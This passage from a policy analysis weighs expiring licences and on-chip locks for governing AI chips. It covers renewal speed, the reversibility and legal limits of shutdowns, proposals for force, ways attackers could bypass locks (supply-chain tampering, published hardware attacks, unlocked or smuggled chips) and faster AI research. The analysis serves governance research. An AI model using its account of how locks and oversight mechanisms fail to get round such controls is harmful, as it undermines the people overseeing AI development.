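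The drawback is that in a longer outage, every chip would stop by the end of the fourth day. An issuer should prefer the daily licences if it can reliably restore its service within three days. Otherwise, it would have to accept either a bigger reserve or more accidental shutdowns.

### Making people act to keep the chips running

Licences that lapse by default can give slow decision-makers much of the speed of automation, because the chips stop unless officials renew them. In the earlier example, officials noticed the forbidden run on day three but took another 15 days to trace the chips and agree on a response. Suppose they can already tell which data centre looks suspicious, and they suspend its renewals while they investigate. With one-day licences and no reserve, the run stops by day four, when it is about 14% complete. The officials can still take 15 days to investigate and agree on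 a response, but the owner now has a strong reason to help them finish sooner.

The advantage of expiring licences depends on how the issuer handles routine renewals. If each of 100,000 chips contained 10,000 security blocks, daily licences would require a billion signatures a day, so software would have to produce them. If that software signs every request until an official tells it to stop, the chips keep running when people do nothing, and most of the advantage is lost.

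An issuer could avoid this by asking officials to approve each data centre once a week, and letting the software sign daily licences only while that approval was current. If the officials were unsure or couldn't agree, the approval would lapse and the data centre's chips would stop. The weekly approval might still become a formality, especially if the officials had hundreds of data centres to consider and every refusal brought complaints.

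### How quickly a violation could become dangerous

In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie doubted that a few hours of rule-breaking could be decisive. If they were right, officials usually have time to investigate, and a daily licence is fast enough. AI has since become much better at research, so their judgement needs checking against newer evidence.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which examined internal data at the AI developer Anthropic. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR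 found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

If research went twice as fast as before, a developer who broke the rules for 90 days could make the progress that used to take six months, but one who broke them for a single day would make only two days' worth. For one day to bring six months' worth, research would have to go more than 180 times its old speed. METR's estimate is therefore a good argument against 90-day licences, but it is very far from showing that enforcement has to act within hours.

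The acceleration might continue, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The estimate has several steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast.
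2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. This raises the estimate to around ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times, although Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Near the end of that year, progress could be fast enough to make even a one-day delay in enforcement harmful.

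The same model suggests that control over chips would still slow this process. If labour and compute matter equally, cutting the compute for experiments to a quarter would halve the rate at which algorithms improve. The true effect would probably be larger, because the AI systems doing much of the labour need chips too.

Other readings of METR's findings are less alarming. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that nobody credited that doubling to AI agents. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later,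 in which case its speed-up might not keep growing.

An issuer should avoid fixing licence lengths years in advance, whichever side of this argument is right. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An issuer that also expects too little acceleration can shorten the next licence, but it can't take back running time already granted.

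A mathematical result from September 2026 is better evidence that a short run can matter. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is about a century of continuous work by one agent, done in less than four days.

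If the 88-hour run had been forbidden, one-day licences could have interrupted it. Adding a three-day reserve might have let it finish, because the chips could then run for up to 96 hours. To stop the run, officials would also have had to notice before it ended that it differed from other uses of the chips.

A proof is an unusually favourable case for speed, because the agents needed no laboratory or factory and could check their work by computer. Building a weapon would take longer. Searching for software flaws is more like mathematics, so a few days of computing could probably do the most harm through cyberattacks. However, a dangerous capability does not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but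 thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Aarne and Petrie's judgement about hours therefore still looks reasonable, but extending it to several days would be unwise. This favours daily licences over monthly ones for the largest clusters, and it favours on-chip rules for any limit that people can define precisely in advance.

### Stopping a training run or a finished model

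The calculations for training assume that the danger ends when the chips stop. A large training run needs many chips working together for weeks, and if they stop early, the model is left unfinished. The developer can keep the latest saved version, which may already be useful, but needs the chips back to improve it much further.

A finished model is a file that people can copy, and each copy may need only a few chips to run. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker would have to unlock many chips to break the rules on AI development, but might need to unlock only one to extract a powerful model from the protected system. Suppose one chip in 10,000 can run without a licence. A cluster of 100,000 chips would contain ten of them. Those ten alone would need nearly 800 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but they might be able to start running a finished model the same day.

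For finished models, automatic action is most valuable before anyone copies the file, when a rule on the chip can stop it from going to an unprotected device. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the receiving chips would let people use the model without extracting it or removing its safeguards. An issuer could stop every copy on such chips by withholding licences, but could not stop a copy that had reached an unlocked chip, however short the licences were.

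Aarne and Petrie also consider applying the strictest controls only to research chips, while the chips that serve finished models to users stay under a baseline ruleset that rules out research. An issuer could then give research chips daily licences without risking a sudden interruption for every hospital or business that relies on a model.

That division is becoming harder to draw. If METR is right that AI now speeds up AI research considerably, some of the most important research consists of finished models writing code and planning experiments. On a chip, this work may look much like serving any other customer. An issuer that gave long licences to the chips serving finished models could therefore leave AI models doing research on them for weeks after it had stopped the training cluster.

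## Whether a shutdown can be undone

Supporters call these locks reversible because a new licence restarts the chip. Someone who asks whether a shutdown can be undone may want to know more than that:

- whether the chips will work again
- whether the owner can recover the lost work, and the people who relied on the chips can get their services back
- whether the owner, or its country, can regain its position among its rivals

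Suppose a company has 100,000 chips halfway through a 29-day training run, and another 5,000 running a finished model that helps hospitals read scans. The issuer wrongly suspects that the run is forbidden and stops renewing licences for the whole site. Ten days after the chips stop, investigators find the mistake. The issuer signs new licences, and all 105,000 chips are soon back at full speed.

The hardware is unharmed, but the company has lost 24 million chip-hours of training, worth $48 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company can resume from its last saved copy of the model, but it has to repeat any work the chips did after that. The hospitals can send the delayed scans again, but that can't undo a ten-day delay in finding a patient's tumour. A competitor that was a week behind has released its model first and signed up some of the company's customers.

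The issuer could pay the company $48 million, but it could not repair the harm to the patient. It could restore the company's lead only by holding back a competitor that had done nothing wrong. All three losses count toward *C*, the cost of a wrongful stop in the earlier error-threshold model.

A government could also use a temporary shutdown to win a permanent concession. During a trade dispute, for example, it could withhold the licences for a rival's chips until the rival gave in. Renewing the licences would make every chip work again but would not reverse the concession.

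Some lasting loss is desirable when the violation is real, because a developer that broke the rules and then got its lead back would have little reason not to try again.

### Steps that are permanent

Some parts of these designs can disable a chip for good. The clearest case is the tamper response that Petrie and colleagues propose, which can optionally include blowing the chip's fuses. A chip that only wiped its secrets might still be able to calculate, but it would lose the private key it uses to sign claims about its work. A regulator could then no longer verify that work, so a strict agreement might forbid the owner to use the chip.

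Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Otherwise, someone who took over the issuer's computers might be able to destroy a country's chips instead of just stopping them. The separation wouldn't stop a saboteur inside the building, who could presumably trigger the circuits by drilling into the enclosure. Rough handling might also trigger them. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year.

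Losing every copy of the issuer's signing key would be far worse, because Petrie's embedded chips could never accept a replacement key. Chips with a firmware lock might still be recoverable, because the manufacturer could sign new firmware containing a different public key, if the locked chips could still load it.

Ordinary restarts could also permanently disable parts of a chip in one version of the embedded design. Petrie suggests counting licences with 2,000 one-time switches. Daily licences would use 1,825 of them in five years, leaving 175 for the extra licence the chip needs each time it loses power, or about 35 restarts a year. If the chip restarted much more often, it would run out of switches before the five years were up, and the licensed blocks would never work again. A designer could prevent this by adding more switches, but only before the chip is made.

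The way a chip stops can also damage the work in progress. Each embedded block counts its own operations, so the busiest blocks would probably use up their allowance first. The chip might then produce wrong results before its owner noticed, and a copy of the model saved at that moment could be useless. Owners would need to know when the allowance would end and to keep older copies.

### Slowing a chip before stopping it

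No licensed AI chips are in use, so evidence about recovering from shutdowns has to come from automatic restrictions on other things. These are only analogies, because none of them was meant to prevent dangerous AI development.

Nvidia itself sells a product that slows down and then partly stops without a licence. Its virtual GPU software lets simulated computers, called virtual machines, use a GPU in a data centre, mainly for graphics. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* sets out the stages:

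| Time since start-up without a licence | Graphics | General computing on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working |

A newer edition of NVIDIA's guide keeps the 20-minute and 24-hour stages. Full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a licence, although users may have to restart programs they opened during the slowdown. A licence lasts one day by default, and administrators can set it to anything from ten minutes to a week. The software keeps retrying a failed request and warns users through pop-up messages or logs.

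Petrie's embedded chips start locked, whereas Nvidia's virtual machines start at full speed, presumably because Nvidia would rather give away a little computing than interrupt a paying customer. But a dishonest user could apparently restart the machine every 20 minutes and never reach the slowdown. A lock meant to stop forbidden training would have to prevent this by starting locked and using the slower stages only after a valid licence had expired. Nvidia's product is good evidence that staged restrictions are practical on GPUs, but its restrictions run in software, so it isn't evidence that they can resist a hostile owner.

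A trial in Uganda provides better evidence of how people respond to a reversible lock. Fenix International sold small home solar systems on credit. If a customer missed a payment, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the customer paid again. Fenix also lent money for school fees to customers who had finished paying for their systems, and it could lock a borrower's system if the borrower fell behind on the new loan.

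Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) tested the effect of this lock in *Digital Collateral* by randomly varying the loans customers were offered. Some were offered a loan with the lock, and others the same loan without it. A third group was offered the loan with the lock, but those who accepted then learned that Fenix would not use it. These borrowers had been as willing to risk the lock as those who actually faced it, so any difference in repayment between the two groups came from the lock itself.

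The lock reduced defaults by 19 percentage points and raised the lender's rate of return by 49 points. About two-thirds of the improvement in repayment came from giving borrowers a stronger reason to pay, and the rest from riskier customers turning the loan down.

The earlier working paper, also called *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021), reports that the typical household with a lockable loan went without its solar system for 50 of the first 200 days. Some of those days were a choice, since a household could skip paying when it didn't need electricity. The lender could easily reverse each lock, but a later payment could not give a family back the evenings it had already spent in the dark, and those losses added up.

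The working paper also has a model in which a weaker lock can be better for everyone overall. Let *v* be the value of the system to a household, *p* the payment due, and *λ* the share of the value that the lock takes away. A household that has the money will pay if:

*λv* ≥ *p*

Suppose the system is worth 10 and the payment is 4. A household that can afford the payment would lose 10 under a full lock and 5 under a lock that removes half the value, so it will pay in both cases. If the lock removed only 30%, the household would lose 3 and wouldn't pay. A household that has lost its income can't pay under any lock. The half-value lock takes 5 from that household instead of 10, and is just as effective on households that can pay.

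If a fault at the issuer keeps an AI company's licence from arriving, pressure cannot help the company comply, just as it cannot help a household with no income repay a lender. Slowing the company's chips by half does less harm than stopping them, and a slowdown may still be enough to make other owners answer an inspector's questions. The comparison does not hold when the owner is doing something dangerous, because a household that keeps its lights on without paying harms only the lender, while a developer could finish a forbidden training run at half speed. A partial slowdown therefore suits late paperwork and weak suspicions better than a training run that is nearly complete.

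### Restarting after a mass expiry

In December 2018, an expired certificate cut off mobile services in several countries. A certificate is a digital credential with an end date, and software may refuse to work after that date. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) reports that the certificate was in two versions of the software some mobile operators used in their core networks. Those operators included O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan, according to Mobile World Live's *Ericsson takes blame for widespread outages*.

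*O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom, describes the slow recovery after the certificate expired at 4:30 in the morning. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes but took around 12 hours to find a fix. Engineers then restored services in stages, because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the network. 4G service was not fully back until 3:12 the next morning, almost 23 hours after the failure.

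The certificate was written into Ericsson's software, and O2 didn't know it could cause a failure. Ofcom found that O2 had taken all appropriate steps and that its tests weren't designed to find this kind of fault. Owners of licensed chips would at least know that their licences expire. Frequent renewal would also expose many faults early, whereas a certificate that lasts for years gives engineers little practice at replacing it. But the issuer's own computers would depend on certificates too, and one of those could expire unnoticed.

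A 24-hour slowdown like Nvidia's would have given O2 just enough time to complete the repair. If an AI chip stopped an hour after its first warning, its owner would probably still be looking for the cause.

Staggered expiry dates would also help. Suppose licences last seven days, owners renew them at the last moment, and a fault at the issuer takes 12 hours to fix. If every licence in a country expires at the same time each week, the fault has about a 7% chance of stopping every chip. If expiry times are spread evenly over the week, the fault will stop about 7% of the chips. The average number of stopped chips is the same, but staggering prevents the worst case. With only 7% of chips stopped, many owners could rent replacements, and engineers could start work on the fault before it affected everyone else.

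The issuer also needs spare capacity for a restart, when a data centre with 100,000 embedded chips would need its daily billion signatures all at once. If the issuer normally spread these over a day, it would produce about 11,600 per second. With no spare capacity, restarting the data centre would take a full day after engineers had fixed the original fault. With ten times the capacity, it would take 2.4 hours. An issuer with limited capacity should decide beforehand which customers to restart first.

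### Warnings and the rush before a halt

A warning gives an honest owner time to save work and move customers elsewhere, but it also lets a violator know how much time is left. Economists have studied a similar problem in stock markets, where a circuit breaker automatically halts trading after a large price change.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the main index rose or fell by 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% it stopped for the rest of the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. on 4 January and reached the 7% limit at 1:33, after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended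 the system from the next day, after four trading days.

SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that the regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the fall but had a "magnet effect". Investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell early, which brings the halt closer. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts and investors also complained that the two limits were too low and too close together.

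Research mostly supports the idea of a rush. Jian and colleagues used second-by-second data on index futures, which are contracts based on the future value of the index. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the number of offers available to them did not increase significantly. This pattern did not appear in a comparison period before the breaker existed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a theoretical model that their market data support. Kim, Suardi and Zhao also find that the halts failed to calm the market, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

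The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. Chen and colleagues' model predicts a sharp rise in volatility near a halt, whereas Jian and colleagues found more jumps but no increase in ordinary volatility. Jian and colleagues also say that no major economic news affected the market while the breaker was in force. Yet SHINE reported that the Chinese currency had fallen to a five-year low that week and that investors feared the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Some of the selling would probably have happened without a breaker.

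An AI developer that expected to lose its licence could rush a forbidden training run by postponing other work and using all its chips, and could copy the unfinished model to unlocked hardware. A government that expected a rival to withhold licences in a crisis might start a forbidden run while it still could. Renewing the licences later would not undo either action.

A staged slowdown limits how much a violator can gain from a warning. If 100,000 chips ran at full speed for one hour, to allow work to be saved, and then at a tenth of that speed for 23 hours, they could complete about 0.5% of a run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with 3.5% in a full day at normal speed. For services that must answer quickly, keeping a tenth of the chips at full speed would be better than slowing them all.

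The saved copy is harder to deal with because an innocent owner might lose a great deal of work if the chips blocked all saving, but an ordinary copy would let a violator continue elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues describe a possible solution in which the guarantee processor encrypts a model before it leaves the chip, so that only certain other protected chips can decrypt it. An honest owner could then resume from the encrypted copy, but a violator couldn't use it on unlocked hardware.

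This makes warnings much safer for chips with guarantee processors. Petrie's simpler locks cannot control where a saved model goes, so an issuer using them would have to decide whether advance notice was worth the risk. Even without notice, owners would always know when their current licences ran out.

### What international law asks

If a state issues the licences, refusing to sign one might break a promise to another state. International law sometimes permits this as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

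Article 49 allows a state to take countermeasures only to persuade another state to meet its obligations, not to punish it. As far as possible, the countermeasures must also let the state taking them resume its own obligations later. Suppose two states have promised to sign licences for each other's chips, and one secretly exceeds the agreed compute limit. If the other stopped signing until the violator complied, that would fit Article 49 well, but destroying the signing key or the violator's chips would not.

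The article is about resuming an obligation, so it doesn't require the other state to get back everything it lost. A ten-day stop could satisfy it even if companies lost contracts and patients waited for their results. Other Commission rules give some protection against those losses. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury, and Article 50 bars them from affecting obligations to protect fundamental human rights. A state that cut off computing for hospitals might violate both.

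Automatic enforcement is harder to reconcile with Article 52. Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the other state to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to protect its rights without that notice, but a licence system that always skipped notice would be hard to defend as urgent.

States also have a legal reason not to act on weak evidence. According to the Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, because they are lawful only if the other state actually broke an obligation. An issuer that stopped chips when it thought a violation was only 2% likely would usually turn out to have acted unlawfully, even if stopping them was the better choice under the error-threshold model.

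States could avoid much of this difficulty by writing the conditions for withholding a licence into their agreement. A refusal that followed the agreement would not be a breach, so it would not need to qualify as a countermeasure. If a state had never promised to provide licences, refusing them would usually be unfriendly but lawful. Either way, a private company whose chips had stopped would probably have to seek a remedy under national law.

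### Critical services and appeals

Exempting critical services would prevent some of the harm that a later licence cannot repair. In the example of the wrongly stopped data centre, the issuer could have kept renewing the licences for the 5,000 chips that served hospitals while it investigated the other 100,000. A baseline ruleset could protect the same service without relying on the issuer's judgement.

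An exemption for the whole company would be too easy to abuse, because the developer could move its research onto the hospital chips. Exempting only a particular model and the software around it, which a guarantee processor could check, would be safer. With Petrie's simpler locks, the issuer would have to limit the number of exempt chips and send inspectors to check how those chips were being used. Even 5,000 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, so an exemption of that size should not last indefinitely.

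Owners also need a quick way to challenge a stop. Each extra day, the company in the example loses another 2.4 million chip-hours, worth $4.8 million at the assumed rent. Without a deadline, an issuer could prolong a shutdown indefinitely while still calling it temporary. A rule might require the issuer to give its reasons within one day and an independent reviewer to decide within five. Investigators who needed longer could ask for an extension but would have to show what they had found so far.

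A missed legal deadline would not re-enable the chips, because they would still need a signed licence. The issuer could sign a licence on the day of the shutdown and leave it with the reviewer, who would release it if the deadline passed. In Petrie's embedded design, the chips would have to stay powered on throughout the appeal, because restarting them would make the stored licence useless. A reviewer with a separate signing key could issue a new licence at any time, but might also be able to license every other chip in the scheme.

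## Whether the locks hold and cover enough chips

An expiring licence limits only developers who can't break the lock and can't get enough chips without a lock. Some people who want strict limits on AI doubt that either condition would hold. They think governments would need stronger measures to enforce the limits, such as sabotage, air strikes or inspectors stationed in data centres.

### The case for stronger measures

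*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, so the rivals would try to disable the project first. They call this standoff MAIM, after MAD, the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They have little faith in a voluntary pause and write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, they say, and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

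This reasoning counts against relying on locks alone, because a state has plenty of time and equipment to attack the chips in its own buildings. Protecting those buildings from other states is much harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Under their plan, states would still escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and considering missiles only if those failed. The three think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also support firmware locks, mainly to keep smuggled chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but expect the locks only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

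*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the milder steps might not last. If better surveillance and security made AI projects very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a missile fired at a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war. Aarne and Petrie suggest a mutual power to withhold licences. This would add another step short of missiles, so even someone who expects states to rely on sabotage has a reason to build locks.

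The best-known call for force is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a TIME magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked governments to cap the computation used in training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, make international agreements and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. In a reply reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he said he meant destroying the data centre itself, even if the country had nuclear weapons.

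The air strike comes last on his list, but the list has few steps between tracking and the strike. He takes this position because of how much he thinks is at stake. If a single superintelligence built too early would kill everyone, a lock that stopped 19 out of 20 secret projects would not be good enough.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has more steps and much more detail. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

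Scher and colleagues chose this approach because they think the security in today's chips is too weak for anyone to govern them remotely. An owner whose chips are in an unknown place can decline to install new firmware. They would still like locks, which would permit more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. Drawing on CNAS's estimates, they allow two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret. They think retrofitting older chips might take another one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

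If a country broke the rules, others would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. An attacking state would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The treaty's executive council would then review the attack. It would begin with only the United States and China as members and act by consensus, so it presumably could not condemn an attack by either.

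### What an attacker has to beat

Petrie designed the embedded security blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion and expert knowledge of chip hardware. A more ambitious goal is to stop a government that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a government may have helped make the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. The design aims to protect 10,000 chips or more, so an attacker who unlocks a handful has not defeated it.

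Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of separate blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to defeat them one after another.

A simple calculation shows how much redundancy can help. Suppose the attacker has to defeat all *N* blocks on a chip, any failure ruins the chip, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Then:

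chance of unlocking the chip = *q*^*N*

With 10,000 blocks and a 99.9% success rate on each, the attacker would unlock about one chip in 22,000, and would need to start with about 220 million chips to get 10,000 working ones. But if the success rate rose to 99.99%, 37% of the chips would survive, and about 27,000 would be enough. Redundancy therefore works very well against an unreliable attack, but much less well against one that almost never fails. Real attackers might also need to defeat only most of the blocks rather than all of them, which would improve their chances.

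The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But ten thousand copies of one circuit share the same design mistakes, so an attacker who found a flaw in the logic might be able to use it on every copy. Petrie's mixture of block types is meant to limit this danger, but it can't do much about a stolen signing key that every type accepts.

Ansari doubts that a block could be as small as 40,000 transistors once designers had added protection against physical attacks. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it doesn't undermine the whole design, because 10,000 blocks three times that size would still take up only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

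Ansari worries more about the supply chain. Even a rich government could not afford to open and alter thousands of finished chips one by one, but someone inside a factory could add a hidden weakness to a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors closely examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices had the weakness, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and if 10,000 had it, the chance would be above 99.99%. Large-scale tampering is therefore much harder to hide than a few altered chips, as long as inspectors can recognise the weakness.

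For this reason, Ansari thinks the goal should be to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. International inspectors take a similar approach to nuclear material. But detecting tampering doesn't stop a chip, so people would have to act on the evidence, and enforcement would no longer be fully automatic.

### The record of weaker restrictions

The nearest evidence of how long a chip lock might last comes from restrictions that manufacturers put on their products for commercial reasons.

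| Restriction | When it began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining | February 2021 | About three weeks on the first card; about a year for a stronger version |
| Nvidia's half-speed limit on AI arithmetic in GeForce gaming cards | 2018 | About eight years on the oldest cards and four on the newest affected |
| Confidential computing on recent Intel and AMD server processors | Late 2022 to early 2023 | Just under three years |

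Nvidia's mining limit roughly halved the speed at which some of its graphics cards could mine Ethereum, with the aim of leaving more cards for gamers. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released test software that removed the limit from the first card to have it. The company introduced a stronger version in May, but by May 2022 miners could restore full speed on most cards. They had a strong incentive to do so because faster mining earned them more money every day.

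The GeForce limit lasted much longer. It halved the speed of a kind of matrix arithmetic that AI programs use, and Nvidia didn't apply it to the professional versions of some of the same chips. In October 2026, hobbyists removed it from three generations of cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. The peak speed of the RTX 4090 doubled, but real programs gained much less, and chatbots produced text at about the same speed. The limit may have lasted so long partly because most owners had little to gain from removing it.

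Confidential computing is closer to what a chip lock needs. It lets a customer run private work on someone else's machine and check that the machine is protecting it. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which broke these protections on current Intel and AMD servers using less than $1,000 of equipment. It also let them make unprotected work on an Nvidia AI chip look protected. The attack required physical access to the machine, and the manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks.

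Their reply is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own building, but under a licensing scheme the person with physical access may be the one trying to break the lock. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's existing security features don't protect it from physical attack, and lists several earlier failures of Intel's SGX, an older system for keeping work private. A capable owner would therefore probably get past licences built on today's commercial security.

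This record is most worrying for Petrie's firmware lock, because once someone has turned a bypass into a program, other people can use it without much skill. Three separate projects were soon offering the GeForce unlock. An attack that needs hours of laboratory work on each chip can't spread this way, so the embedded design should hold up better, although we can't tell from the record how much better.

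A lock can be useful even if someone eventually breaks it. If older chips stay useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, a lock that held for three years would cover much of that period, but 14 months would be too short. People would probably put far more effort into breaking the locks on licensed AI chips than those on gaming cards, because each AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a government might badly want to use it.

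### Chips without locks

Nobody would pay to break a lock if buying a chip without one was cheaper. At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft treaty, the $1 billion for Petrie's project could buy about 32,000 H100s, or 16,000 if smugglers charged double, not counting the cost of buildings and electricity. A very strong lock would add little protection until chips without locks became scarce.

Chips without these locks are plentiful at present. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and ran as one cluster at 40% of full speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. They are probably spread among many owners, but a tenth of them could do the same work in about two months.

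The true number of smuggled chips could be quite different. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, but researchers have to estimate how much smuggling remains undiscovered. If half of it is undiscovered, the total is twice the known amount, and if nine-tenths is, the total is ten times the known amount. Even a lower figure would leave enough chips for several secret projects, and locks on future chips would not restrict the ones already smuggled.

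Legally sold chips are easier to find. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records. Owners would then register their chips and send some back for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie expect most of the chips to be fairly easy to find, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority. They also accept that nobody could rule out secret government data centres.

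New chips would soon provide more computing power than the old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide half of the total after 10 months and about 6% after 40 months.

Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. After 40 months, the unmonitored 6% would contain almost as many working chips as there were at the start. Their share of computing power is what matters if the worry is that a cheating state will win a race. But if a fixed amount of computation is enough to build a model that could kill everyone, locking the other 94% doesn't help much.

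Locks would not cover Chinese-made chips unless China agreed to install them. Experts disagree about how soon China could replace American designs. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas and another that its newest chips are approaching the performance of recent Western ones. Ansari concludes that governments have a limited time to act while a few manufacturers can still impose locks on most of the world. A country that makes its own chips can leave out the locks, so Aarne and Petrie expect that states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need them.

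Gaming cards are a smaller gap. Aarne and Petrie think regulators could probably exempt them, and that anyone is unlikely to train a leading model across large numbers of home computers. A company could still fill a warehouse with the cards, so MIRI's draft treaty counts a cluster's total computing power and memory, whatever kind of chip it contains. By Nvidia's published figures, matching the arithmetic speed of 16 H100s would take 96 RTX 4090s with the half-speed limit, or 48 without it. But 54 of these cards have more memory than 16 H100s, so the treaty would cover a cluster of that size even with the limit in place. Counting memory as well as speed makes the rule much less vulnerable to someone removing the limit.

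### Falling compute requirements

Even a complete census of chips would become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that, each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability to about a third of what it was the year before. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut requirements to about a seventh.

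The next table shows how long unlocked H100s running at 40% of full speed would take to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. It gives the time needed now, and after three and five years of such progress. The second column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a data centre of that size.

| Unlocked H100s | How easy to find | Now | After three years | After five years |
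|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 29 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 289 days | 11 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8 years | 107 days | 12 days |
| 100 | Starting to become quite difficult | 79 years | 3 years | 119 days |

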